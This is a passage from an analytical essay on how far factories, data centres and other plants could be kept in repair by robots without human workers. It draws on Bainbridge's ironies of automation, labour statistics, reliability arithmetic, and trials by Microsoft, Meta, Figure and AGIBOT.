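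The alternative is to leave the machines as they are and build robots that can work wherever people can. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* discusses whether the robots' hands and durability are good enough. *Toward deep automation*, an essay on AI and manufacturing, calls the idea of humanoids simply replacing people in factories "cartoonish". Both approaches could work in principle, so the layout of today's machines is probably a temporary obstacle, though it will last longer in old plants than in new ones.

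### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, thinks unwritten knowledge could be a serious problem. In a discussion with Ajeya Cotra for Asterisk, he imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but all the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem, and Lee believes there are similar cases throughout the economy.

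Cotra replied that AI systems would already have gained this knowledge through reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, because automating those workers' jobs would be profitable. She also said that AI systems might become good enough learners to manage without it. They could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and work out the rest by experiment.

Mechanics' training supports both sides. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, each year apprentice millwrights, who install and move machinery, get at least 144 hours of technical instruction and up to 2,000 hours of paid training on the job. This suggests that most of the skill comes from practice, as Lee's argument requires. But the apprenticeship takes only about four years, and machinery mechanics typically train for little more than a year. So the knowledge is learnable, at least with experienced colleagues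 and working machines nearby.

Bainbridge also worried that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had acquired when they still ran the process by hand. She thought operational knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so later generations of operators would not have those skills. The engineer likewise described companies struggling to stay competent as experienced employees left.

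Cotra's first reply works best for common tasks, which produce plenty of training examples, and for tasks valuable enough to justify the effort. Clara Collier, the discussion's moderator, pointed out that there may be less incentive to automate the many suppliers further up the chain. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would cover most of these jobs together, much as language models learned many skills at around the same time. Cotra's second reply matters more for rare faults, but experiments take time and can break things. Lee's estimate of decades is a guess about an event that has never happened, and it applies to people who would have to relearn everything. His example is good evidence that manuals are not enough, but we can't infer much from it about how quickly a very capable AI could fill the gaps.

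### The cost of the last few per cent

A factory may leave a job to people simply because they are cheaper. Bainbridge argued that people would always have a substantial role in automated systems, partly because the value of the product may not justify the cost of automating some parts of the operation.

The median annual wage in the US repair trades was $63,510 in May 2024. At that wage, a recurring fault that takes up 5% of a mechanic's time would cost about $3,200 a year, or $16,000 over five years. A machine to deal with the fault would have to cost less than that, including its design, installation and own repairs. Even if benefits and overheads doubled the cost of the mechanic, the budget would be small for a custom robot system. The factory also saves no wages unless it can reduce its staff, because it still has to pay the mechanic to do the other 95% of the work.

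A factory that needs very little repair work can use a specialist repair firm instead of employing a full-time mechanic. These firms employ about 10% of American machinery repairers and can divide one person's time among many customers, which makes it cheap to leave the last few per cent of repair work to people.

Lee made a similar argument about humanoid robots in Asterisk. He said that for most tasks, a simpler machine can do 90% of the work more cheaply and reliably than a humanoid, and a person can do the rest, such as putting the box of parts next to it. Del Rey describes a similar split at Amazon, where a robot called Vulcan handles only the items on the top and bottom shelves of four-shelf storage units, and people pick and stow the rest.

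The engineer's company shows why a business might stop there. Its cells had all the problems in the table, but were still more productive than manual machining, and the company made a lot of money. The engineer thought almost everything could be automated in theory, but estimated that a system able to make nearly any metal part would take 100 to 1,000 years of labour from the top 1% of engineers.

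Cost is probably the best explanation for why people still do simple, frequent jobs, but it is not a complete one, because some companies tried hard to automate more and failed. FANUC's cabinet factory still needed some staff after 22 years of effort. The engineer's company presumably meant to use the driverless carts that it bought and then left idle.

The cost argument also depends on having people to hire. Lee noted that if a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1% of the work that its robots can't do, that person has to be in Chile. An industry with no people would have to automate that last 1% whatever it cost.

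### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's paper already covered much of this, mainly for process industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers often see human operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them, but leave them the tasks that the designers can't think how to automate. The operators can end up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support for doing them.

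Those tasks may also be harder than the old job. Physical skills decline without practice, so a once-expert operator who takes over may make the process swing back and forth around its target. Something has probably already gone wrong by then, so the work takes more skill than usual. The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who takes over in an emergency can't do that.

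People can't simply watch for trouble either. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to something that hardly ever changes. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the process, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Operators may also dislike the job. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

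Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. If a production cell fails once a year instead of every week, its mechanics fall out of practice.

Researchers still use Bainbridge's paper. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues returned to it in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (2012) because society had become highly dependent on complex technology. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further, arguing that engineers tend to treat variability in human performance as a liability, even though few of their usual solutions, including automation, would work without it. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's points to office work in which AI agents do the job and a person is supposed to intervene if something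 goes wrong.

Her description of leftover work has held up well. The operators' duties in Philips' job advertisements, from clearing faults to packing, are a fairly arbitrary collection. Her account of emergencies applies less to many factories. She accepted that a process should shut itself down automatically where this is simple and cheap, and a machining cell can usually stop and wait until morning. Emergencies are a more serious problem for aircraft and for plants that can't safely stop.

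Her claim that there will "always" be substantial human involvement is weaker. She based it on cost and on the public's refusal to accept high-risk systems without people, and neither shows that machines couldn't do the work. Some of her ironies also come from human limitations. Software can watch a sensor for a year without losing concentration, and it needn't lose a skill it seldom uses. If AI systems could repair machines as well as monitor them, these problems would mostly disappear, although rare faults would still provide little experience to learn from.

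### How many people repair machines?

The United States had about 538,300 industrial machinery mechanics, machinery maintenance workers and millwrights in 2024, and half of them worked in manufacturing. Manufacturing employed more than 12.8 million people, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producing the goods of the future* (2026), so the specialists working there made up about 2% of its workforce. The share of workers who do repairs is higher, because this figure leaves out electricians, general maintenance workers and operators who clear jams as part of another job.

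The number of mechanics is likely to grow. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest growing occupations* (2026) lists industrial machinery mechanics among the top 20, with projected growth of 18% from 2025 to 2035. Over the same period, the bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) shows 3.5% growth for all jobs and a 0.4% decline for production jobs. The bureau attributes the decline to automated machinery. Its previous projections, for 2024 to 2034, showed mechanics gaining 41,200 jobs in manufacturing, more than any other occupation, which the bureau attributed to the need to maintain the new machines.

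The same 2024–34 projections, however, show a 3% fall in the number of machinery maintenance workers, who mostly do basic upkeep such as cleaning, lubrication and minor repairs. Mechanics are taking over some of their tasks, and software that predicts when machines will need attention makes scheduling more efficient.

These projections are better evidence about past automation than about future AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and says in a technical note that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster. A robot that could do a mechanic's job would be an advance of that kind.

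Amazon's warehouses aren't factories, but they use many robots and give an idea of how many people a single site needs to maintain them. Amazon said that its new warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, would eventually have 2,500 employees, and that sites of this type would need 30% more people in reliability, maintenance and engineering. A New York Times report from October 2025, reproduced in the blog post *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, counted more than 160 robotics technicians among about 2,000 employees, or roughly 8%. It put the number of robots at a thousand, or about six per technician. Amazon's description mentions "thousands of mobile robots", so each technician may look after many more.

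The extra technicians don't make up for the jobs that the robots replace. According to internal documents seen by the Times, Shreveport employed a quarter fewer people than it would have without automation. With a staff of 2,000, that is nearly 700 fewer jobs, about four times the number of technicians. Amazon expected that the following year the site would need only about half the staff it would have needed without automation. The company said the documents were incomplete and reflected the view of one group within it. Brady had told Del Rey that a warehouse with 1,000 employees might have just as many or more after adding robots. That could be true if it handled far more orders, but the documents suggest that Amazon was planning for fewer people at some sites. At an older warehouse near Atlanta with about 4,000 workers, it expected to handle 10% more items with up to 1,200 fewer people.

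Amazon's robotics plans included a long-term goal of automating 75% of its operations, the Times reporter Karen Weise said in Alabama Public Radio's *Amazon wants to use robots to avoid adding over 500,000 new jobs* (2025). At its warehouse in Tracy, California, hundreds of robots carry goods, sort parcels and move carts, and employees now do more monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting, according to Stenlund's *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (2026), a Swedish article based on a Business Insider visit.

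## What would a plant need to keep itself in repair?

A plant can keep itself in repair only if its machines fix faults at least as fast as new ones appear, and only while it has the parts to do so. Suppose a plant has N machines, each has f faults an hour on average, and the recovery share, the fraction fixed without a person, is c. People have to deal with the rest:

calls for a person per hour = N × f × (1 − c)

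### Two hundred machines for 30 days

A plant with 200 machines would have two faults an hour if each machine had a fault every 100 working hours on average, like the imagined machining cell. If the machines could handle 99% of those faults themselves, a person would still be called every 50 hours on average. To average 720 hours, or 30 days, between calls, the machines would have to handle about 99.93%.

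If faults occur at random, a plant that averages one call every 30 days has only a 37% chance of getting through 30 days without one. The chance of a period without a call is e^(−x), where x is the expected number of calls and e is about 2.718. For a 90% chance of 30 days (720 hours) without a call, the expected number has to be about 0.105. That requires a recovery share of about 99.993%, which means the machines can fail to deal with only about one fault in 14,000.

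| Recovery share | Average time between calls | Chance of 30 days without a call | Machines still working after a year if nobody comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 hours | Practically none | Practically none |
| 99% | 50 hours | Less than one in a million | 42% |
| 99.9% | 500 hours | 24% | 92% |
| 99.93% | About 720 hours | 37% | 94% |
| 99.99% | 5,000 hours | 87% | 99% |
| 99.993% | About 7,100 hours | 90% | 99% |

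The last column assumes that each machine runs until it has a fault the plant can't fix, and then stands idle. At 99%, a machine runs for an average of 10,000 hours before that happens. After a year, or 8,760 hours, e^(−0.876), or about 42%, of the machines are still working. If the machines work independently, the plant still makes 42% of its usual output. If they form a single line in which every machine is essential, production stops at the first such fault, after about 50 hours.

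How often a plant needs people depends on f × (1 − c), the rate of faults that the machines can't fix, so a higher recovery share doesn't always mean fewer calls. If machines start to jam more often but clear every jam themselves, the recovery share rises and people get as many calls as before. Cutting the fault rate to a tenth would reduce calls as much as raising the recovery share from 99% to 99.9%. If minor stoppages were 95% of all faults, machines that could clear all of them but make no other repairs would still need a person every ten hours.

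The required success rate also rises with the size of the system. In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) assumes that a data centre in space needs about 400 standard maintenance jobs a year for each megawatt of computing. If robots complete 99% of them, a one-megawatt system needs outside help four times a year, but a one-gigawatt system needs it 4,000 times. At 99.99%, the larger system still needs help 40 times a year.

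Turyshev counts a job as an exception only after the robots have tried again, changed tools and sent another robot. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time would reach 99.9% within three attempts if the attempts were independent, but often they aren't. A robot that can't loosen a seized bolt, for example, will probably fail again for the same reason.

Verifying such a high recovery share would also take a long time. To be 95% confident that the machines fail on no more than one fault in 14,000, engineers would have to see them fix about 42,000 faults in a row. At two faults an hour, that would take 2.4 years. A company with many identical plants could gather the evidence faster, as long as it didn't keep changing the machines.

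### Faults that come together

This arithmetic assumes that faults are independent and occur at a constant rate, neither of which is quite true. Turyshev models a part's failure rate as high at first, when defective units fail, then roughly constant, and finally rising with wear. The mean time between failures describes only the middle period well. A plant that installs 200 spindles in the same month may have little trouble with them for years and then need to replace most of the bearings at about the same time.

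A single event can also disable many machines at once. DCD, a data-centre trade publication, describes an outage at a Microsoft site in Australia in which a dip in mains voltage shut down cooling units. Restarting a unit is not hard, but too few staff were on site to restart them all, and the temperature rose until an automated system began shutting down servers to protect them.

Such events hardly change the average number of faults, but they can rule out long unattended runs. Suppose the 200-machine plant has an average of one event a year that it can't recover from by itself. Even if it fixed every ordinary fault, it would have only a 92% chance of running unattended for 720 hours. To keep that chance at 90%, it would have to recover from 99.998% of ordinary faults by itself. With two such events a year, the chance would be at most 85%, even if the plant fixed every ordinary fault.

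The best defence is to limit how much any one event can affect. Turyshev recommends dividing a system into groups with separate power, cooling, software updates and batches of spare parts. Meta (2024) similarly uses what it calls maintenance trains, taking a small group of servers out of service, applying all the upgrades they need, then moving on to the next. A faulty upgrade should therefore reach only a few servers before somebody notices, but Meta needs enough spare capacity to do without the servers it is working on.

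### Repair robots that need repairs

Suppose robots do all the repairs. Each can complete m repairs an hour and has b faults an hour of its own. With R robots, the plant has Nf + Rb faults an hour and can make Rm repairs. To keep up, Rm must be at least Nf + Rb, which gives

R ≥ N × f ÷ (m − b)

If b is as large as m, the robots break down as fast as they can fix one another, so no number of robots can keep the plant in repair.

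The same 200 machines have two faults an hour between them. If a repair takes two hours (m = 0.5) and each robot breaks down every 50 hours (b = 0.02), the plant needs 2 ÷ 0.48, or about 4.2 robots, so it must have five. The robots' own faults add little repair work, because the five together break down only once every ten hours.

If an average repair takes 40 hours, however, the plant needs 2 ÷ 0.005, or 400 robots, twice the number of machines, and four out of five repairs are to the robots themselves. Cutting the repair time to 30 hours would reduce the number to 150. At 50 hours, the robots can't keep up at all. A robot that is useful beside a human mechanic can therefore be far too slow to maintain a plant that has no mechanics.

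Five robots is also a bare minimum. They would be busy 84% of the time, and whenever several machines broke down together, some would have to wait. Turyshev recommends planning for robots to be busy no more than 60% to 70% of the time, because waiting times grow very quickly beyond that. At a limit of 70%, the plant would need seven robots.

Repairs can cause faults too. *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes how technicians in Microsoft's data centres disturb nearby fibre-optic cables when they reach for a faulty part, which can interrupt connections that were working. If each repair caused 0.2 new faults on average, the imagined plant's two faults an hour would become 2.5, and it would need six robots instead of five to keep up.

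The formula also assumes that the robots can reach and repair each other. Turyshev tries to make this possible with replaceable joints, cameras and cables, fixed arms that can repair mobile robots, and tow points that work without power. Maintaining a one-megawatt system would occupy one robot for only about a fifth of its time, but he thinks the system needs three or four robots so that one breakdown doesn't end all maintenance. If each of four robots is available 95% of the time and any two can do the essential work, at least two are available 99.95% of the time. Turyshev calls this figure optimistic because a software error or a broken rail could disable all four.

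### Why spare parts become the next limit

A plant with enough capable robots will still stop if it runs out of parts. If the 200 machines together have two faults an hour, and one fault in 20 needs a new part, they would use about 880 parts a year.

Parts that fail often are fairly easy to stock. The store has to cover the expected demand until the next delivery, plus a margin for bad luck that grows with the square root of that demand. Turyshev considers a type of computing cartridge that needs replacing 24 times a year across a one-megawatt system. If a delivery takes six months, the expected demand is 12, and a stock of 21 gives about a 99% chance of not running out. Larger systems need fewer spares for their size because random variations partly cancel out. At ten megawatts, the stock per megawatt is about 30% smaller.

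Parts that are rarely needed are harder to stock. Suppose the plant has 1,000 kinds of part, needs each kind only once every ten years on average, and gets a delivery every six months. If it keeps one of each, it will still run short of about one kind between deliveries. Keeping two of each would make any shortage unlikely, but the plant would be storing 2,000 parts and using only about 50 between deliveries. Real machines can have many more kinds of part, as FANUC's stock of spares shows.

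Spares may also share a defect with the parts they replace. Turyshev therefore suggests holding extra stock for each event that could destroy many identical parts at once. He would also salvage working motors, sensors and connectors from broken units, which would delay the stock running out but not prevent it.

His orbital system shows how much a robot-maintained plant could still depend on industry elsewhere. In the nominal case, a one-megawatt system has a mass of about 61 tonnes and needs 6.6 tonnes of supplies a year, so it would receive its own mass in a little over nine years. About half of the supplies are planned replacements for ageing or outdated hardware. Without deliveries, the plant would have to make its own parts, which takes far more machinery than a repair shop needs.

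### Leaving broken machines in place

A plant can avoid repairs for a time by starting with more machines than it needs and abandoning those that break. If it needs 100 working machines and starts with 200, with a recovery share of 99%, it would have enough for about nine and a half months. Starting with 400 would only double that to 19 months, because the extra machines break down too.

This worked very well for computers in Microsoft's Project Natick. In the spring of 2018, Microsoft lowered a sealed steel tube of servers, filled with dry nitrogen, 36 metres to the seabed off Orkney in Scotland. The trade publication DCD reports that the tube held 855 servers and was left unattended for 25 months and eight days, though Microsoft puts the number of servers at 864. Six of them failed in that time, compared with eight of 135 similar servers on land.

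Those numbers fit Microsoft's *Project Natick* page, which puts the failure rate at one-eighth of that of the land-based control group. With so few failures, though, the control group's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about three to more than 20 times as high. The cause is also uncertain. Microsoft's researchers suspected that nitrogen was less corrosive than air and that it helped to have nobody bumping into the equipment, while DCD also mentions the steady temperature. The trial changed all three at once. If the absence of people was part of the reason, technicians' presence in ordinary data centres causes some of the faults they fix.

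The undersea servers ran unattended about 25 times as long as the 30 days often claimed for FANUC's factory, and the evidence for their run is much better. But they were also far more reliable than factory machines, with one failure for every 300 years of combined running time. At a recovery share of 99%, each machine in the imagined plant has a fault about every 14 months that the plant can't fix. To match the servers, the plant would need a recovery share of about 99.996%. A server also takes in only electricity and data and gives off heat, whereas a milling machine needs a constant supply of metal and sharp cutters, and somewhere for the metal chips to go.

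Natick also relied on people. They built the tube, and bringing it back up took calm seas, a barge with winches and a full day. Microsoft expected to replace all the servers in such a data centre about every five years. Noelle Walsh, who runs its data-centre operations, later told DCD that the trial had worked but that she wasn't building undersea data centres anywhere. Asked about data centres run by robots without people, she said "we need people". Experts quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* thought the design had never been feasible for businesses.

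Leaving failures in place also works less well when machines depend on each other. As Hong and colleagues note, one failed network link or memory module can disable a significant part of an AI computing cluster. Providing a spare for every link or module would be too expensive and use too much energy. In this respect, an AI cluster is more like an assembly line than like the servers in the tube.

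Spare capacity helps a plant keep running until a repair is made. Turyshev considers a system that loses a tenth of its capacity once every five years on average. If a replacement takes 180 days to arrive from Earth, the system loses about 1% of its output over time. With a reserve unit that starts within a day, it loses less than 0.01%. The broken unit still has to be replaced before the next one fails.

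### Parts made to be swapped

Designers can raise the recovery share by turning many different repairs into one standard job. In Turyshev's orbital data centre, robots replace whole units instead of mending circuit boards. Computer chips and storage come in cartridges of up to 35 kilograms. Pumps, batteries and power converters come in units of 50 to 150 kilograms, and radiator panels and robot arms in units of up to 500 kilograms. Only a catastrophic failure would require a new spacecraft of several tonnes.

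To swap a cartridge, the system first moves the cartridge's computing work elsewhere, shuts off the power and coolant, and checks with separate sensors that it is safe to continue. The robot takes hold of the cartridge before unlatching it, and measures the force as it pulls. It then inspects the empty bay, inserts the replacement and tests the connections. If any step fails, the robot must still be holding the cartridge, with the power off. Each cartridge also needs a second release mechanism in case the main latch sticks.

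Turyshev would give most of this work to specialised machinery similar to a tool changer. He considers it speculative that robots could route loose cables or repair badly bent structures by themselves, and argues that designers shouldn't expect general AI to make up for hardware that is hard to maintain. This is sensible advice for a system nobody has built yet, but it helps less with the millions of machines already designed for human mechanics.

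Making the system easier to repair also makes it heavier. In the nominal case, Turyshev adds about 12 tonnes of robots, latches, valves, spare parts and a reserve unit to 49 tonnes of working hardware, an increase of 25%. This is an estimate for a design that has never flown. Turyshev notes that two existing examples of repair in space don't come close to showing that robots could do hundreds of swaps a year by themselves. Astronauts serviced the Hubble Space Telescope, whose instruments were built to be replaced, and operators on the ground steer Dextre, the robot that changes batteries and cameras on the International Space Station.

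### Robots that maintain data centres

Data centres are a good place to try robotic maintenance because they have many similar parts, and their software already detects most hardware failures. Technicians still do most of the repairs by hand. According to Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure*, they can take from many hours to days to service a failure.

Hong and colleagues at Microsoft Research describe the usual steps when a network connection fails. A technician first unplugs the transceiver, a small device that converts between electrical and optical signals, waits a few seconds and plugs it back in, which is surprisingly effective. If the fault returns, a technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the cable. If that fails, they replace the transceiver and eventually the cable, which often means laying a new one above or beside the racks. Finally, they replace the network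 card or switch.

By 2024, the researchers had built robots for the first two steps. One has a narrow gripper that can push between cables, move them gently apart and pull out a transceiver. Another separates the transceiver from its cable, cleans both and inspects them. It can inspect a cable with eight fibres in less than 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person can, and the whole cleaning operation takes a few minutes. If it can't confirm that everything is clean, it asks a person for help. The team wasn't yet working on robots to lay new cables.

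This approach could raise the recovery share quickly at first, because the easiest steps fix many of the faults. People would still have to do the harder work, such as threading new cables. Hong and colleagues report no success rates, so we can't tell from their work how many faults would still need people. They define five levels of automation, from fully manual work (level 0) to a data centre that needs no human supervision for any repair (level 4). They placed their own robots between levels 2 and 3, where machines do particular tasks but people still supervise, and thought that a fully self-maintaining data centre was many years away.

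One of the biggest problems for Hong and colleagues was the variety of the hardware. Large data centres use dozens of transceiver designs. The end that plugs into the equipment is standard, but the end that people grip varies in shape, material and stiffness. Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments* that crowded cables also make it harder for a robot to see what is there and decide what to do. Hong and colleagues suggest redesigning the hardware so that robots can handle it. They also doubt that humanoid robots suit this work, because even technicians' fingers often don't fit between the cables.

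Meta's trials in 2026 were more varied but don't seem to have got much further. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which relies on WIRED's interviews with current and former Meta workers, describes a pair of two-armed robots that have practised cabling in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. They are slower than technicians and work under supervision. Meta is also testing an arm that turns servers off and on, and machines that reseat components at its Prometheus site in Ohio. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* describes one of the Ohio machines as a robotic arm on a kind of scissor lift.

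One Meta worker estimated that robots could eventually take over up to 80% of the work. TechRepublic applies the figure to cable-swapping robots and only some roles, while Wilkins (2026), in *As If There Was Any Question About Data Centers*, applies it to a different robot arm and the whole workload. Either way, it is a guess about the future. Even if robots reached a recovery share of 80%, the imagined plant with 200 machines would need somebody every two and a half hours. That could save a company a lot in wages, but the plant would still be far from running without people.

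The robots Meta already uses need a fair amount of help. Its inventory robots have trouble with corners and cables, and their greyscale cameras can't tell a green status light from a red one. Workers have to carry some machines between buildings. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots aren't equipped for the dense cabling in Nvidia's GB300 AI systems. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that there had been many pilots and demonstrations but "no provable working solution". Meta says it needs more skilled workers, and has started programmes to train thousands of electricians, mechanics and plumbers a year.

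### Remote repairs inside fusion machines

Fusion researchers have used robotic arms for difficult repairs since the 1990s because people can't always go inside their machines. The Joint European Torus (JET), which ran near Oxford from 1983 to 2023, heated hydrogen in a ring-shaped vessel until its nuclei fused. In 1997, experiments with tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, left the vessel too radioactive for people to work in. The next year, operators working entirely by remote control replaced the divertor, the part that takes much of the exhaust heat.

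A long jointed boom carried a two-armed manipulator called Mascot into the vessel. In the control room, an operator moved a matching pair of arms and could feel the forces that Mascot encountered. Engineers had designed the parts for remote handling and rehearsed the work on a full-size model. Between 2009 and 2011, operators used the same method to reline the vessel with new tiles.

ITER, a much larger fusion machine under construction in southern France, will have a divertor made of 54 cassettes of about 10 tonnes each. Remotely operated vehicles are supposed to move the cassettes along rails and out through openings in the vessel, so that people can replace them without going in. Designers also have to plan how to recover a vehicle that breaks down inside, since it could block the way for everything else.

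JET's recovery share was close to zero by the definition used here, because people planned and steered the repairs. Technicians also maintained the manipulators. But the work shows that mechanical arms can carry out intricate repairs when a skilled person controls them and the parts are suitable. An AI system that could replace the operators would remove much of the human work at a machine like JET. It would make less difference at an ordinary factory, where a worn bearing may be behind a cover and out of reach of any robot arm.

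## How close are general-purpose robots to doing repair work?

General-purpose robots now do simple loading jobs on production lines, but nearly all the evidence that they could repair machines comes from short laboratory demonstrations. Robot makers are training software to supply the skill that human operators supplied at JET. Researchers disagree about whether such software would be enough, or whether robots also need better hands and sturdier bodies.

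### How robots learn to move

A conventional factory robot repeats movements that an engineer has programmed. A robot with learned control uses a neural network instead. Many times a second, the network takes in camera images, joint positions and often a written instruction, and computes the next small movement of each joint. The network has to learn during training what to do when a part lies at an odd angle, because nobody writes a rule for it.

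Most training starts with demonstrations. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's description of the method. People steer a robot through a 10-to-30-second task hundreds of times, record each attempt, and train a network to imitate the recordings. This works for jobs that are too messy to program, such as folding a towel, which can crumple in countless ways.

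Videos of people at work are easier to collect than recordings of robots, but they contain no measurements of force. Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, decided to spend a billion dollars over a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. About a month later, its robots' success at chores had risen sixfold, according to *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot* (Koetsier, 2026). A sixfold rise could be from 1% to 6% or from 15% to 90%, so the figure doesn't show how often the robots succeed.

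Robots can also learn by trial and error, usually in simulation, where falls do no damage. Figure trained its walking software on thousands of randomly generated terrains, and a robot running the same network then climbed real stairs with no further training. Walking suits this approach because stiff legs on hard ground are fairly easy to simulate, while a kinked cable or a rusty screw thread is much harder.

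Trial and error on real robots is slower but avoids that problem. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, describes robots that practised difficult tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso, while people stepped in to correct them. The practice more than doubled the robots' output and roughly halved their failures.

Learned control could help with unplanned faults because the network responds to the current camera image. If a bolt slips out of the gripper, a trained network can pick it up again even if nobody planned for that slip, whereas a fixed program carries on as if the bolt were still there. One network might also handle many rare faults if it has learned how covers, screws and connectors generally behave, so a factory would not need a separate program for each of its 500 kinds of fault.

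A robot that picks up a bolt it dropped is still doing its original job, but when it finds a worn bearing, it has to work out what new job to do. Some developers use a language model to choose the job and a faster network to control the movements. This combination is promising, but it can fail if the robot has never practised movements like those the job requires.

### Figure's robots at BMW

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month trial of the company's second robot model, Figure 02, at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robots took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where ordinary robot arms welded them. The Figure 02 robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts for over 30,000 cars. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025)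 reports that the trial used two robots.

The trial had three targets:

- **Cycle time:** 84 seconds for the whole cycle, of which loading could take 37.
- **Accuracy:** all three parts placed correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift, to within 5 millimetres.
- **Interventions:** no shift in which a person had to pause or reset the robot.

Figure did not publish its results for any of them, as Assembly Magazine pointed out. Its totals allow a rough check on speed. At three parts a cycle, 90,000 parts is 30,000 cycles, so the robots averaged one cycle every 150 seconds of running time. They may still have met the 84-second target if they spent much of that time waiting for the line or doing tests.

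The 99% accuracy target was too low for unattended work. At 84 seconds per cycle, a robot could complete about 430 cycles in a ten-hour shift, and at that accuracy it would misplace parts about four times. It could meet the target for interventions only by noticing and correcting those mistakes itself.

The forearm failed more often than any other part of the robot. It had to fit three directions of movement into a small space and get rid of the heat. It also contained a circuit board that relayed signals to the wrist motors, and cables that flexed as the wrist moved. Flexing wires had also damaged two robots at the machining company whose engineer listed its faults. Figure removed the board and the moving cables from its next model, Figure 03. Figure describes hardware failures at BMW as "minimal" but gives no number, so we can't calculate a mean time between failures.

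The humanoid robot Figure 03 went to BMW's Spartanburg plant in 2026 to sequence parts, which means putting incoming parts in the order the assembly line will need them. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls this a "first demonstration", and Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* also describes it as a test.

Figure's longest public run was in a simpler setting. In the first half of 2026, three of its robots turned packages on a conveyor belt so that the barcodes faced down. They handled 249,560 packages in 200 hours, or one every 2.9 seconds, according to heise's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. Chief executive Brett Adcock said there were no failures, although robots sometimes dropped a package or put one down wrongly. He also said the software resets itself when a robot gets stuck, as quoted by Glitchwire, a minor news site. A reset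 can help with software faults, but it can't repair broken hardware such as a forearm.

### AGIBOT's 140 hours

The Shanghai company AGIBOT has put its G2 robots on a tablet production line owned by the electronics manufacturer Longcheer in Nanchang, China. The robots take tablets from a conveyor, place them in testing equipment and sort the good from the faulty. In April 2026, AGIBOT (2026) announced "over 140 hours of cumulative continuous operation" with less than 4% of the time lost to stoppages.

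The word "cumulative" suggests that the 140 hours were the sum of shorter runs. In one unbroken eight-hour run, a robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error, according to CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026). A 4% loss over 140 hours would be 5.6 hours. AGIBOT says the robots needed "minimal human intervention" but doesn't say how often people stepped in.

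Even the success rate is uncertain. AGIBOT's website gives it as over 99%, but the copy of the announcement carried by the Australian news agency AAP gives it as over 99.9%. At the stated peak of 310 tablets an hour, a 99% rate would mean about three failures an hour, and a 99.9% rate would mean about one every three hours.

A six-day livestream from the same factory in June provided better evidence. AGIBOT (2026) reports that the robots worked for more than 64 hours and completed 64,828 tasks with a 99.99% success rate. That rate means six or seven failures, or roughly one every ten hours across all the robots. This is very good for a loading job, but if each failure needed a person, the line would still be far from running unattended for 30 days.

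At least one failure needed a person to fix it. Zhang (2026), in *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*, reports that a robot lost contact with the testing equipment early in the livestream and two tablets ended up stacked together. The robot reported the fault, moved to another station and was working again about two minutes later, but somebody had to sort out the tablets by hand.

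To make the line this reliable, a joint team from the two companies fixed about 60 problems between December 2025 and the livestream, including faulty sensor readings that made robots collide and commands that got lost between machines. Li Long, who runs Longcheer's robotics business, told Zhang that engineers still have to train the robots for every new application. That is manageable for a job that a robot will repeat thousands of times a day, but it is a serious problem for repairs, because many faults are so rare that fixing each one counts as a new application.

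AGIBOT's newer contracts are mostly for the same kind of work. In November 2026, it agreed with Lens Technology, a Chinese maker of phone parts, to have dozens of G2 robots load and unload stations on smartphone testing lines, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026).

### Who builds and repairs the robots?

In *BotQ* (2025), Figure announced a factory that could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year. It promised that its humanoids would help build others there before the end of the year, by assembling components and carrying goods between stations. The announcement named only two steps that Figure had already chosen to automate, and both used narrow automation. A dispenser greased the gearboxes, and a robot picked up, scanned and tested battery cells.

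A year or so later, the factory had made more than 350 Figure 03 robots and had gone from one a day to one an hour in under 120 days, according to Figure. The company had reached the hourly rate but had not kept it up for long, since 350 robots would take only about 15 days at that pace. Its update describes more than 150 networked workstations, over 50 inspection points and more than 80 tests for each finished robot. It doesn't mention humanoids assembling anything or give the number of people at the workstations, so people probably still do most of the assembly.

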